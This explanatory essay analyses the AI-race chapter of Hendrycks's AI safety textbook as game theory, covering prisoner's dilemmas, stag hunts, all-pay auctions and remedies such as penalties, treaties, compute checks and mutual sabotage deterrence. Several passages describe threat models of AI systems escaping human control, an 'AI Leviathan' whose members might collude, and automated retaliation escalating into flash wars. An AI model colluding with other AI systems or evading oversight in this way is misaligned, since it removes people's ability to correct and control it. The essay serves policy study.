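# The AI Race as a Collective Action Problem in Hendrycks's AI Safety Textbook

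## The chapter's argument: why caution by one party fails in an AI race

*Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* is a university textbook about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) and how societies might manage them. Its author, Dan Hendrycks, is a machine-learning researcher who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and created MMLU, a well-known test of language models. The center announced the free online text in a 2024 post, *AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, and CRC Press published the first print edition, dated 2025. Chapter 7, "Collective Action Problems", is about how members of a group can each act sensibly but together produce a result that none of them wants. Much of it concerns AI races, in which companies or states develop or adopt AI faster and less carefully than they would if their rivals held back.

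The chapter opens with everyday cases. Trees in the Rockefeller forest in California average more than 350 feet, because each needs to reach the light above its neighbors. If all of them were 200 feet shorter, each would get the same light with much less growth, but if only one were shorter, it would be in the shade. Hendrycks finds the same structure in long working hours and military budgets. People and governments compete for position relative to others, and any who cut back alone lose it.

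Hendrycks argues that convincing companies or governments that their actions are dangerous may not slow them down, because they may accept a high risk in order to "stay in the race". The racers could all agree about the danger and still go on, so the argument doesn't depend on their being ignorant or reckless. A party that slows down or adds safeguards without any assurance that its rivals will do the same loses its place while they continue.

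Heads of leading AI companies have described their own position in much the same way. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Asked if he would support a pause that all his competitors joined, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

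### The prisoner's dilemma

Game theory is the branch of mathematics that studies choices whose results depend on what others choose. Hendrycks starts with its best-known example. Police have caught two would-be thieves, Alice and Bob, inside a house and are holding them in separate cells. They have enough evidence to charge both with trespassing, but they need testimony from one of them to charge burglary. If both stay silent, each serves one year. If only one confesses, the one who confesses goes free and the other serves eight years. If both confess, each serves three. The table gives Alice's payoff and then Bob's, with years in jail as negative numbers.

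| | Bob stays silent | Bob confesses |
|---|---|---|
| Alice stays silent | −1, −1 | −8, 0 |
| Alice confesses | 0, −8 | −3, −3 |

Confessing is better for Alice whatever Bob does. If he stays silent, she goes free instead of serving a year, and if he confesses, she serves three years instead of eight. Confessing is therefore her dominant strategy, the best move whatever the other player does. Bob faces the same choice, so both confess. This is a Nash equilibrium, because neither can do better by changing only their own choice. It is also Pareto inefficient, meaning that another outcome would be better for someone and worse for no one. If both had stayed silent, each would have served one year instead of three.

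In an AI race, cooperating means holding back and defecting means pressing ahead. The comparison with the prisoner's dilemma depends only on the order of the jail terms, not their exact lengths. Defection is dominant if a developer does better by pressing ahead both when its rival presses ahead and when its rival holds back. The second condition is easier to doubt for AI, since it implies that a developer would keep taking serious risks even after everyone else had stopped. If only the first condition holds, the game is a stag hunt, in which each player prefers to make the same choice as the other. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both stable in a stag hunt, so players who trust each other can keep cooperating. Some critics think the AI race is a stag hunt.

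### What repetition adds

Companies and states deal with each other repeatedly, which changes their incentives. If Alice confesses today, Bob can punish her by confessing tomorrow. If she then stays silent, he can reward her by staying silent too. The political scientist Robert Axelrod ran tournaments between strategies for this repeated game, and a very simple one, tit-for-tat, often won. It cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's last move. In a single match, a tit-for-tat player tends to score the same as its partner or slightly worse. But Axelrod ranked strategies by their total score over all matches, and two tit-for-tat players gain by cooperating with each other, which two habitual defectors fail to do.

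The jail terms above determine how likely another round must be for cooperation to be Alice's better choice. Suppose Bob stays silent until Alice confesses, then confesses in every later round, and each round has a chance *w* of leading to another. If Alice always stays silent, she expects to serve 1/(1 − *w*) years in total. If she confesses now, she serves nothing this round and three years in every later round, for an expected total of 3*w*/(1 − *w*). Silence is better when 3*w* is more than 1, which means the chance of another round is above one in three.

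Cooperation breaks down if the players know which round is the last. Nobody can retaliate after that round, so both players defect in it. Because they will defect then regardless, cooperating in the round before earns them nothing, so they defect there too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Rational players therefore cooperate only if they are unsure when the game will end.

Hendrycks therefore rejects the idea that repeated interaction is enough to produce cooperation. Tit-for-tat does well only where enough of the other players cooperate. Extortion strategies mostly mirror the partner but add about as many unprovoked defections as the partner will tolerate. The United States and the Soviet Union interacted repeatedly in the nuclear arms race and often chose to build more weapons. One could add that an AI race may have few future rounds. A company that expects a single decisive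 winner, or a disaster that ends the race, has little reason to fear what its rivals will do later.

### Corporate races: an auction in risk

Hendrycks's example for companies is the release of chatbots. Some developers delayed theirs over worries such as misinformation. Others released first and gained attention and investment, and the cautious developers then rushed to market. In repeated-game terms, the early releasers switched from cooperating to defecting. Hendrycks names no company in this passage and does not measure how much safety work anyone dropped, so the example illustrates the mechanism but does not test it.

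He formalizes this in the attrition model, which resembles the game of chicken, where two drivers head straight at each other and the one who swerves loses. Rivals compete for a prize by bidding the probability of catastrophe they will tolerate. The highest bidder takes the whole prize if no catastrophe happens. The auction is "all-pay" because everyone, including the losers, bears the risk that the race creates.

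Hendrycks writes that, in this model, two rivals with the same understanding of their competition will race up to a loss of one-third in expected value, so a competitor who values the prize at *X* will accept a 33% chance of an outcome worth −*X*. Market pressure may make companies act as though the prize were worth almost as much as survival. If so, he suggests, they might accept a 33% risk of existential catastrophe. Humanity would have about a 30% chance of surviving three such races in a row.

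### Does the 33% figure hold?

The arithmetic does not work as printed. At a risk of one-third, a racer who would otherwise win gains *X* two times in three and loses *X* one time in three, for an average of *X*/3. That is a loss of two-thirds of the prize, twice the stated loss. To lose only one-third, the racer would have to stop at a risk of one-sixth.

The two figures agree if a catastrophe only forfeits the prize, so that the outcome is worth 0 instead of −*X*. The racer then expects 2*X*/3, a loss of one third. Some models of AI races make this assumption. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes one that Armstrong and colleagues published in 2016, in which disaster gives every competitor a payoff of 0. Losing to a rival who avoids disaster is still worth something in that model, unless the competitors are complete enemies. But the winner loses only the prize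 in the model's disaster, while an existential catastrophe would also take away everything the winner had before the race.

Hendrycks cites two works for the number. One is *AI Governance*, a handbook chapter by Allan Dafoe (2022). Dafoe imagines a leader for whom winning would be as great a gain over the status quo as nuclear war would be a loss, and concludes that this leader should be willing to race up to a 33% chance of nuclear war. If the gain and the loss are each *X*, a one-in-three chance of war is an expected loss of *X*/3. The buyer in an ordinary auction pays and gets the item, but a nuclear war would presumably destroy the prize along with everything else. Counting the lost prize brings the expected loss back to two-thirds of *X*.

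The one-third payment comes from the other work, the textbook *Algorithmic Game Theory* (2007). Nisan's chapter on mechanism design considers two bidders with private values, meaning that each knows what the prize is worth to them but only the range of values the other might have. All values between 0 and 1 are equally likely. In an ordinary auction, where the winner pays the winning bid, each bidder does best to bid half of their own value, and the seller receives 1/3 on average. The average is also 1/3 if the winner pays the loser's bid instead. By a general theorem called revenue equivalence, the same is true of the all-pay auction. A bidder with value *v* then bids *v*²/2, which averages 1/6, so the two bidders together pay an average of 1/3.

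The one-third is what both bidders pay together, as a share of the highest value that either could have. Dafoe writes that each player pays one-third of the prize's expected value, which is also correct, since the expected value is 1/2 and a third of that is 1/6, half of the combined one-third. Both statements are averages over bidders who care a little and bidders who care a lot. A bidder at the top of the range bids half the prize, so the result does not set one-third as the limit of what a determined racer would risk.

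The figure also depends on what the rivals know about each other. If "the same understanding" means that both put the same value on the prize and both know it, the outcome is much worse. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996), in *The all-pay auction with complete information*, showed that two such bidders each bid a random amount between zero and the prize's full value, with every amount equally likely. On average their bids add up to the full value, and neither can expect to gain from taking part. Dafoe mentions another family of contest models in which two players use up half the prize's value. Reasonable models therefore put the share lost at a third, a half or the whole.

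The argument still holds qualitatively. Racers who understand the danger will still accept some risk, and the more they stand to lose by coming second, the more risk they will accept. How much they would accept is an open question, and 33% is best read as an illustration. The step from corporate rivalry to human extinction also assumes that a company treats its own failure as nearly as bad as the end of the world, even though its owners and staff would survive a bankruptcy.

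Hendrycks and Dafoe largely agree that real races could go beyond what any of these models imply. Competitors may misjudge a risk that nobody has experienced, and those who underestimate it are the most likely to be in front. Dafoe repeats a joke among economists that the quick way to raise $100 is to hold an all-pay auction for $10, since some newcomers always get caught up in the bidding. He adds that each side may see its own conduct as safer than the other's and take more risks in response.

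Fudenberg and Koh reach a similar conclusion with a newer model that doesn't use an auction. Two firms develop a technology until they choose to stop, and a disaster would end all profits for both. A firm gains by continuing as long as a little more development raises its profits by a larger percentage than the percentage chance of disaster it brings. While the risk is low, each firm continues whatever its rival does. Once the risk is high, each would rather stop, but only if the other stops too. If each can see immediately that the other has stopped, the race ends at or beyond the point where a monopolist would have stopped. If they find out slowly enough, racing forever can be an equilibrium, and then disaster is certain. The danger the firms accept depends on profits and on what they can observe of each other, so the model gives no fixed share.

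### Military races: the security dilemma

Two states can end up racing even when neither is trying to win anything. Hendrycks explains this with the security dilemma, an idea he takes from a 1950 article by the political scientist John Herz. Two nations are at peace, but each watches the other's forces. One notices that the other has better weapons, so it builds up its own forces until they match or surpass the other's. The other sees a growing threat and does the same. Each step is meant as defense but leaves both sides poorer and more exposed to accidents and misuse.

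Hendrycks's example is the Cold War. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could risk being the only one to hold back, so both kept adding nuclear weapons to deter the other. The history supports his main point, since both governments saw the danger for decades and kept building. But the Cold War also ended without a nuclear war, and the two countries eventually signed treaties that cut their arsenals.

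Dafoe gives a reason AI could be harder to restrain than nuclear weapons. A state that can still retaliate with thermonuclear weapons after a first strike gains little from its 300th warhead, and he notes that China kept its arsenal below that number for nearly six decades. Advances in AI may keep bringing benefits with no such plateau. Speed adds to the pressure, because if one side's systems respond faster than people can, the other side has to take people out of its own decisions or accept being slower. Hendrycks expects this to push armed forces toward automated retaliation as a deterrent.

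### More than two racers

The last step in the argument is to add more players. In a collective action problem, each of many players gains by letting the others provide a shared good, but all lose if everyone does so. Hendrycks compares it to a group project with slackers and sets it out in a table, where *b* is what each member receives when the others contribute and *c* is what a member gives up by contributing.

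| | The others contribute | The others free ride |
|---|---|---|
| You contribute | *b* − *c* | −*c* |
| You free ride | *b* | 0 |

In both columns the free rider is better off by *c*, so free riding is the dominant strategy. Yet if everyone free rides, everyone gets 0, which is worse than *b* − *c* whenever the shared good's benefit *b* exceeds *c*.

The table assumes that one member's contribution makes no noticeable difference to the total, which limits how well it applies to AI. Suppose each contribution adds an amount *g* to everyone's payoff, including the contributor's. A member then gains by free riding only if *g* is smaller than *c*, and a group of *n* members is better off with everyone contributing only if *n* times *g* is larger than *c*. Both conditions hold only when *g* is between *c*/*n* and *c*, and the lower limit rises from a millionth of *c* in a group of a million to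 a fifth of *c* in a group of five. Only a handful of companies work at the frontier of AI, and if one of them slowed down, the drop in danger might be large enough to outweigh what that company gave up. The free-rider model fits better where many parties are adopting AI than where a few are developing it.

Hendrycks uses the model to describe two outcomes he fears. One is a "flash war", in which several nations install AI defense systems that can retaliate without human approval, because each wants the advantage in speed. A single system mistakes something harmless for an attack and responds, the targeted nations' systems retaliate, and the exchange escalates before anyone can intervene. Keeping a person in the chain may not help much, because if soldiers receive their orders to retaliate from the AI, safety depends on the chance that they will disobey.

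The other is an "autonomous economy", in which companies hand more and more jobs to AI, up to executive decisions, because those that keep human workers fall behind competitors that do not. Each round of automation makes it harder to turn back, and at some point people can no longer steer the economy. Hendrycks thinks this could end badly even if every AI system does what its owner wants, just as sensible drivers still produce traffic jams. He treats it as a collective action problem because he assumes that executives at all the companies would prefer to avoid the result. But executives who expect an automated economy to turn out well would automate with or without rivals, so changing their minds about the danger could make a difference after all.

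## The chapter's way out: changing incentives and building institutions

When payoffs lead rational players to a bad outcome, the obvious fix is to change the payoffs. Hendrycks gives the example of organized crime groups, which threaten members who talk to the police. In his example, anyone who confesses faces a punishment equivalent to three years in jail, on top of any sentence. Two prisoners who stay silent still serve one year each, but a lone confessor now loses the equivalent of three years, and if both confess, each loses six.

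| | Bob stays silent | Bob confesses |
|---|---|---|
| Alice stays silent | −1, −1 | −8, −3 |
| Alice confesses | −3, −8 | −6, −6 |

If Bob stays silent, Alice now prefers to stay silent too, because one year is better than three. If he confesses, she still prefers to confess, because six years is better than eight. Both outcomes are stable, so the prisoner's dilemma has become a stag hunt, as Hendrycks notes. The punishment helps only if it changes what the prisoners do, because if both confess anyway, they serve twice as long as they would have without it.

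### How big a penalty is enough

Suppose the penalty for confessing is *p* years. If Bob stays silent, Alice does better by staying silent too when *p* is above 1. If Bob confesses, she serves eight years if she is silent and 3 + *p* if she confesses, so silence is better when *p* is above 5. When *p* is between 1 and 5, her choice depends on how likely she thinks Bob is to stay silent. To serve the fewest years on average, she should stay silent when that probability is above (5 − *p*)/4.

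| Penalty for confessing | How sure Alice must be that Bob will stay silent |
|---|---|
| 1 year or less | No degree of confidence is enough |
| 2 years | More than 75% |
| 3 years | More than 50% |
| 4 years | More than 25% |
| More than 5 years | She needs no confidence at all |

If a fine is smaller than what an AI company gains by outpacing a careful rival, it only adds to the company's costs. A larger fine can work, but only if companies expect each other to comply, so the regulator must also give them reason to expect this. To make caution the dominant strategy, the fine must exceed what a company loses by holding back while its rivals press ahead, which in an AI race could be most of its business.

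Enforcement matters as much as the size of the penalty. If the gang catches only half of those who confess, a three-year punishment adds a year and a half on average, and Alice must be more than 87.5% sure that Bob will stay silent before silence is her better choice. The penalty also has to apply to everyone. Suppose Alice faces six years for confessing and Bob faces nothing. She stays silent whatever he does, he confesses, and she serves eight years while he goes free. A national law that binds only domestic companies could have this effect by forcing them into unilateral caution.

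Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), all then at OpenAI, treat the same problem more generally in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. They identify five things that make a developer more willing to cooperate: more confidence that others will do so, a larger gain from cooperating together, a smaller loss from cooperating alone, a smaller gain from exploiting a careful rival, and a larger loss if everyone defects. A fine changes only what a company gains or loses by defecting. Joint safety research can reduce the loss from cooperating alone, and openness about how a company develops its systems can raise others' confidence that it will cooperate. Companies can agree on a level of safety and still compete on everything else.

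Another of Hendrycks's remedies is to make the players care about each other. He writes that prisoners who valued each other's sentences as much as their own would both stay silent, because that gives the lowest total sentence. But with his numbers, two perfect altruists could still both confess if each expects the other to. If Bob confesses, the total is eight years if Alice stays silent and six if she confesses. Altruists do need less trust than selfish prisoners facing the three-year penalty. An altruistic Alice should stay silent if she thinks there is more than a one-in-four chance that Bob will.

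### Norms, laws and signals

For larger groups, Hendrycks distinguishes mutual coercion, which works through norms and reputation, from external coercion, which works through laws and sanctions. Both were used during the COVID-19 pandemic, when some communities thought less of people who ignored health measures, and some governments and venues required proof of vaccination for entry.

The two seem to work best together. Askell and colleagues compare two American programs of industry self-regulation, Responsible Care in chemicals and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects nuclear plants. The nuclear program has the better reputation, possibly because a government regulator monitors it and can impose real sanctions. Askell and colleagues also note that drug companies, like AI companies, profit from reaching the market early but don't generally race to the bottom on safety.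 Their most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market pressure make drug companies pay for more of the harm they cause.

American states have begun to apply external coercion to AI developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It gives them 72 hours to report incidents and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to a November 2026 article in the trade publication The Paypers. An Illinois law will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

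These penalties are weak by the reasoning above. For any developer that the New York law covers, the maximum fine for a first violation is less than 0.2% of annual revenue. The laws also mostly punish failure to disclose, so a company that publishes its framework and reports its incidents can still move as fast as it likes. The laws may do more to build trust, since each developer will learn more about what its rivals are doing.

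The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, from November 2026, relies on mutual coercion alone. Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promised outside testing "where appropriate" and alerts to one another about serious incidents. The Next Web reported that the text has no deadlines or common risk limits, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The agreement therefore gives signatories little assurance about several of their most important rivals.

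Hendrycks also sees strict domestic regulation as a signal to other governments that a country would probably keep to an international standard, which may make them more willing to accept one. His governance chapter cites as a precedent President Nixon's decision in 1969 to end the American biological weapons program, which helped bring about the 1972 convention against such weapons. But the Soviet Union signed that convention and secretly expanded its own program. A signal can reassure a government that would cooperate if it trusted the other side, but it doesn't restrain one that would prefer to cheat anyway.

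### Reciprocity and reputation

Hendrycks then discusses five mechanisms that biologists use to explain how cooperation evolves. Competition between groups and favoritism toward kin have little bearing on developers and states. Direct reciprocity, reputation and institutions matter more.

Direct reciprocity, the principle behind tit-for-tat, can sustain cooperation when *w*, the chance of meeting again, is greater than *c*/*b*, where *c* is what a party loses by helping and *b* is what the other party gains. Suppose a developer loses 2 by holding back and gains 5 when its rival holds back. The chance of another round must then be above 40%. At 50%, the exchange lasts two rounds on average, so continued cooperation is worth 6 to each side, compared with 5 for accepting the rival's restraint once and giving nothing back. At 30%, continued cooperation is worth only about 4.3, so cheating is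 the better choice. Even when the condition holds, the best reply to a rival who always defects is to defect, so reciprocity also leaves two stable outcomes.

The calculation changes if a developer could win outright by defecting. With a 90% chance of another round, cooperation is worth 30. If defecting brings a 10% chance of a decisive win, it is the better choice only if the win is worth more than 250, over eight times the value of cooperating. Someone who expects the winner to dominate the world might value it that highly. With a 50% chance of another round, a win worth just over 10 is enough.

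Much depends on how fast AI advances and whether the race has an end. Askell and colleagues note that very rapid progress would make the race more like a game played once. They also consider a race with no end, in which companies keep competing to stay ahead. Companies would still have reason to hurry in such a race, but a cheated rival could retaliate later.

Reputation extends reciprocity to parties who may never deal with each other again. The condition is the same except that *q*, the chance of knowing how someone has behaved, replaces the chance of meeting again. With the same numbers, developers would need to know a rival's record at least 40% of the time. They can see when a rival releases a model but not which tests it skipped, so *q* may be low for the behavior that matters most. Incident reports and outside audits could raise *q*. Hendrycks warns that reputation can also reward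 bad behavior. A government known to be ruthless may get its way through fear, and someone who can damage a company's reputation can extort it.

### The Leviathan

The remaining mechanism is institutions. Hendrycks represents them with a "Leviathan", a power strong enough to punish any aggressor. He takes the example from psychologist Steven Pinker's history of the decline of violence, *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011). In Pinker's "Pacifist's Dilemma", which has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma, two sides choose between peace and attack. The table compares Pinker's payoffs with the two versions in the textbook.

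| Result for one side | Pinker's original | Textbook, without a Leviathan | Textbook, with a Leviathan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose peace | 5 | 105 | 5 |
| It attacks a peaceful opponent | 10 | 10 | −5 |
| Both attack | −50 | −50 | −250 |
| It is peaceful and its opponent attacks | −100 | −100 | −100 |

With Pinker's numbers, attacking is the better choice whether the opponent attacks or stays peaceful. In the textbook's version without a Leviathan, mutual peace gives each side 105 and attacking a peaceful opponent gives 10, so neither side would want to break the peace. Attack is still the better reply to attack, so the game is already a stag hunt. The 105 combines 5 for peace with 100 for "profit". Pinker adds gains from trade in a separate example about commerce, so the textbook seems to have started from the wrong table. Read literally, the textbook's two versions imply that adding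 a Leviathan lowers each side's payoff from mutual peace by 100.

Hendrycks's lesson does hold with Pinker's original payoffs. Peace becomes the dominant strategy, since 5 is better than −5 and −100 is better than −250. But this result depends on a very heavy penalty for mutual war. The Leviathan takes 15 points from a lone aggressor and 200 from each side when both fight. If it took 15 in both cases, each side would get −65 from mutual war, while a peaceful side that was attacked would still get −100. Each side would then have to be about 78% sure that the other would choose peace before choosing it too.

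Pinker adds that a Leviathan must penalize only aggression, because a ruler who punishes everyone to stay in power can do as much harm as he prevents. He also calls world government a fantasy, though he thinks the judgments of third parties, sometimes backed by sanctions, have helped keep the peace between countries. Companies are already subject to governments that could act as a Leviathan. States in a military race have no government above them, so an institution can bind them only as far as they let it or other states back it with force.

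Hendrycks also lists corruption, free riding and inefficiency among the reasons institutions fail. In his governance chapter, he adds that companies may capture their regulators and that liability may penalize them too little and too late. He raises the possibility of an "AI Leviathan" to keep other AI systems in check, but warns that its members might collude and that people could lose control of it.

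### What an agreement between states would need

In the governance chapter, Hendrycks considers what would make an international agreement on AI workable. Much depends on whether one violation would be catastrophic. Many treaties attract members by offering exemptions and light punishments. If a single forbidden training run could cause a disaster, an agreement could not safely offer either, and fewer states would join.

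For civilian AI he favors certifying jurisdictions. Each country would enforce its own rules, and an international body would check whether those rules are suitable and enforced. Aviation already works much like this. The International Civil Aviation Organization sets standards, and the United States can close its airspace to countries that violate them. For AI, governments could deny companies from uncertified countries access to their markets or to advanced chips. Losing this access could hurt a company far more than the fines in the state laws.

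Competition over military AI is harder to address. Hendrycks considers limiting the spread of dangerous systems and setting norms for their use, as governments did for nuclear weapons, but doubts that this would be enough if more investment in AI keeps bringing more military power. Verification, or checking that the parties keep an agreement, could help states that would hold back if they knew their rivals were doing so. But inspectors might need the right to enter any site in a country, and researchers do not yet know which tests would show that a model is safe.

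His other option is a monopoly on the largest computing runs, perhaps through a joint international laboratory. A monopoly would have less reason to take risks because it would have nobody to race against. Hendrycks thinks a monopoly with the right mission would be a much easier route to safe AI than verification and treaties. But a joint laboratory would still need verification, because its members would have to make sure that nobody was training a rival system in secret. A monopoly that one company or country won by itself would also be the prize that makes the race dangerous.

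Computing power is the most promising thing to check. Hendrycks points out that chips are physical objects that inspectors can count, and that a few companies control crucial steps in making them. In 2023 one Taiwanese company, TSMC, made the vast majority of advanced AI chips, using machines from an industry led by the Dutch company ASML. Governments could register chip sales, require cloud providers to identify their customers, or build features into chips that reveal their location. Algorithms are much easier to hide. As they improve, developers can do more with fewer chips, so a limit on computing power would gradually become less effective.

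### The breakout objection

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, calls the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful" in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He argues that if the American and Chinese governments took advanced AI seriously enough to fear it, they would also see that a country a few months behind might never catch up. Each would be tempted to break the agreement and race to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), and would fear that the other was about to do the same. In the terms used above, the reward for defecting would be enormous and the winner would be too strong to punish.

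Aschenbrenner wants democracies instead to build a large lead and use part of it for safety, for instance by pausing for six months at a critical point. A country with a two-year lead would still be ahead after such a pause, unlike one with a two-month lead. Askell and colleagues partly support this view, since they also expect close rivals to find cooperation harder. But a rival that sees a country building such a lead has a strong reason to speed up, which is the security dilemma again. Aschenbrenner also thinks security at American laboratories is so poor that China could steal the key algorithms, which would erase much of the lead. He is open to some agreements, and wants the United States to use its lead to enforce safety norms on other countries, as it did with nuclear nonproliferation.

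Aschenbrenner's objection gets stronger the closer both sides are to superintelligence and the less computing power the remaining steps take. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes stopping earlier. It would halt dangerous advances in AI until development could continue without catastrophic risk. If the halt came while superintelligence was still years of work away, a party that cheated would have to hide a large project for years, and the others would have time to find it and respond. Checks on computing power would then need to catch violations reasonably early, but not instantly.

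### Deterrence without an agreement

Hendrycks later put more weight on threats between states. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which he wrote with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, proposes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state made a bid for superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz summarizes the hope that if states can detect and deter such attempts, the world may be able to avoid superintelligence until the world is ready for it.

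This plan doesn't need a Leviathan, because the rivals impose the penalty themselves. It also offers an answer to the breakout problem, since the punishment comes before the defector has won. But the rivals must notice the project in time, and their sabotage must work. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the leading powers already face this threat, because sabotage by cyberattack or a strike on a data center is easy enough. Their argument is more convincing for a huge training run than for an advance in algorithms, which spies might miss and damage to a data center might not stop.

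Mowshowitz is also unsure that preparing cyberattacks on data centers would do more good than harm. A state that found such preparations in its own networks could take them for the start of an attack. A government might also mistake a harmless project for a secret one and attack it, with no treaty or inspectors to correct the mistake first.

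## Critics: is the AI race a prisoner's dilemma, and is it a race?

Some critics deny that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma, because a developer that builds a dangerous system alone can still lose everything. Others doubt that the United States and China are racing toward the same goal. These disputes affect the remedy. If each side would stop once it trusted the other to stop, an agreement would need to reassure both sides more than punish violations.

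### When building alone is a bad bet

In *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, philosophy PhD student Vaughn Papenhausen argues from the payoffs. Two sides each decide whether to build superintelligence. The winner gains *W* and the loser loses *W*, but there is a chance *q* that the winner loses control of its AI, in which case both sides lose *D*. If neither builds, both get 0. If both build, each has an even chance of winning. The table gives your expected payoff.

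| | The other side pauses | The other side builds |
|---|---|---|
| You pause | 0 | −(1 − *q*)*W* − *qD* |
| You build | (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD* | −*qD* |

If the other side builds, building is better for you too, because pausing would turn an even contest into certain defeat. If the other side pauses, building is better only while *q* is below *W*/(*W* + *D*). The game is a prisoner's dilemma below that threshold and a stag hunt above it, and in a stag hunt each side prefers to match the other's choice.

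If a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, the threshold is a 50% risk of catastrophe. If it is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10%, and at 99 times it is 1%. Papenhausen considers nine conservative, because a catastrophe would mean losing control of the future and probably extinction. Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more, so on these numbers a pause they could trust would be in their interest.

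Hendrycks's example, in which the catastrophe is as bad as the prize is good, is still a prisoner's dilemma by this test, because its 33% risk is below the 50% threshold. At the same risk, the game would be a stag hunt if the catastrophe were more than twice as bad as the prize is good. A reader of Papenhausen's post objected that some people might value winning as highly as they fear doom, for instance if they expect superintelligence to save them from aging. Papenhausen replied that government leaders don't think this way but that heads of AI companies might.

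### Ash's argument about deterrence

Papenhausen was answering Hunter Ash, who argued earlier in 2026 that nuclear deterrence is a poor model for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most or all intellectual work. A country can build nuclear weapons without using them, and the threat of retaliation keeps everyone from firing. But Ash wrote that if AGI is as dangerous as safety advocates believe, building it is the same act as "firing" it. A country that holds back has nothing to retaliate with if its rival secretly builds AGI and keeps control of it. Ash concluded that deterrence cannot work unless the chance of doom is well above 50%.

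The 50% figure is right only if doom is no worse than winning is good. In Papenhausen's game, a side holds back because its own AI might destroy it, and retaliation plays no part. The threshold also doesn't depend on how bad it is to lose to a rival.

Ash's fear does affect how much trust a pause requires. With Papenhausen's payoffs, a side should pause only if the chance that its rival will pause is above (1 − *q*)*W*/(*qD*). Suppose doom is nine times as bad as winning is good. At a 10% risk of doom, a side must be certain that its rival will pause. At 15% it must be about 63% sure, and at 20% about 44%. If losing to the rival is three times as bad as winning is good, the figure for a 20% risk rises to about 62%. So when the risk is just above the threshold, a pause is possible but very fragile.

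### What the model assumes

Papenhausen assumes that the two sides have equal chances of winning, that losing is as bad as winning is good, and that only the winner's AI matters, since the first superintelligence could defeat or prevent any other. The first two assumptions don't affect the threshold. Relaxing the third strengthens the case for pausing, because if the loser's AI could also cause a catastrophe, each side would do better to pause when the risk is high, whatever the other did.

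The model also uses the same *q* for a lone builder as for two racers, although the usual worry about races is that they make developers less careful. Suppose the risk is 20% in a race but only 5% when one side builds alone and can take its time, and doom is again nine times as bad as winning is good. Building alone is then worth 0.5*W*, so each side wants to be the only builder. But racing is worth −1.8*W* to each side, which is worse than the −1.4*W* it gets by letting the rival build alone. This is the game of chicken, which Hendrycks's attrition model resembles, and trust alone would not keep either side from building.

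The two sides may also race because they disagree about the risk. Suppose doom is still nine times as bad as winning is good, but one side puts the risk at 5% and the other at 20%. The optimist expects to gain 0.5*W* by building alone, so it builds whatever its rival does. The pessimist would join a pause, but it builds too because it can see that the optimist will. Both sides, by their own estimates, would have preferred a mutual pause. Verification cannot fix this, because the optimist would cheat even if it were sure that the other side was complying. It would stop only if it faced a penalty worth more than 0.5*W* or raised its estimate of the risk enough.

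### RAND's model of a race to AGI

The policy research organization RAND published a model that leaves more room for the prisoner's dilemma. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, cite Hendrycks's textbook on similar problems in military arms races. In their model, two countries each choose a normal or an accelerated pace. The first to build AGI gets *A*, and the other gets a benefit *B* from adopting it. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance drops to *x*. If either accelerates, both bear a cost *c*, which represents catastrophic risk.

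The game is a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) is greater than *c*. That product is a country's average gain from the better chance of being first. If *c* is greater, the game is what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, here with the structure of a stag hunt. For example, if *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 25%, the product is 2, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma only if *c* is less than 2.

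| | Rival keeps the normal pace | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| You keep the normal pace | 6 | 4 − *c* |
| You accelerate | 8 − *c* | 6 − *c* |

Accelerating alone brings an extra 2, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma when the cost *c* is 1 and a stag hunt when it is 3. In both games, if your rival has already accelerated, you do better to accelerate too, because you bear the cost anyway. This assumes that a second racer adds no further danger, and Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if it did. In this example, you would do better to stay careful if joining the race added more than 2 to your cost.

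Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in each round until someone builds AGI. Until then, both earn returns from ordinary progress in AI. If one accelerates, the other responds by accelerating permanently. In the same example with *c* at 1, each country might earn 1 per round if both are careful, 0.5 if both accelerate, and 2 if it accelerates alone. Cooperation then holds if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, but fails if the chance is 50%. This chance stays fixed in their model. If it rises as AGI gets closer, an agreement that worked early on could collapse near the end.

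Abraham and colleagues conclude that countries will keep having reasons to accelerate until they share an understanding of the risks and have ways to coordinate. Despite the paper's title, their model does not establish that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, because that depends on the size of *c*, which they do not estimate.

### Which moves are available

Much of the disagreement comes from the options each model gives the players. Abraham and colleagues assume that exactly one country will build AGI, so in their model being careful means building it at the normal pace, and a joint halt is not an option. In Papenhausen's game, the players choose only whether to build.

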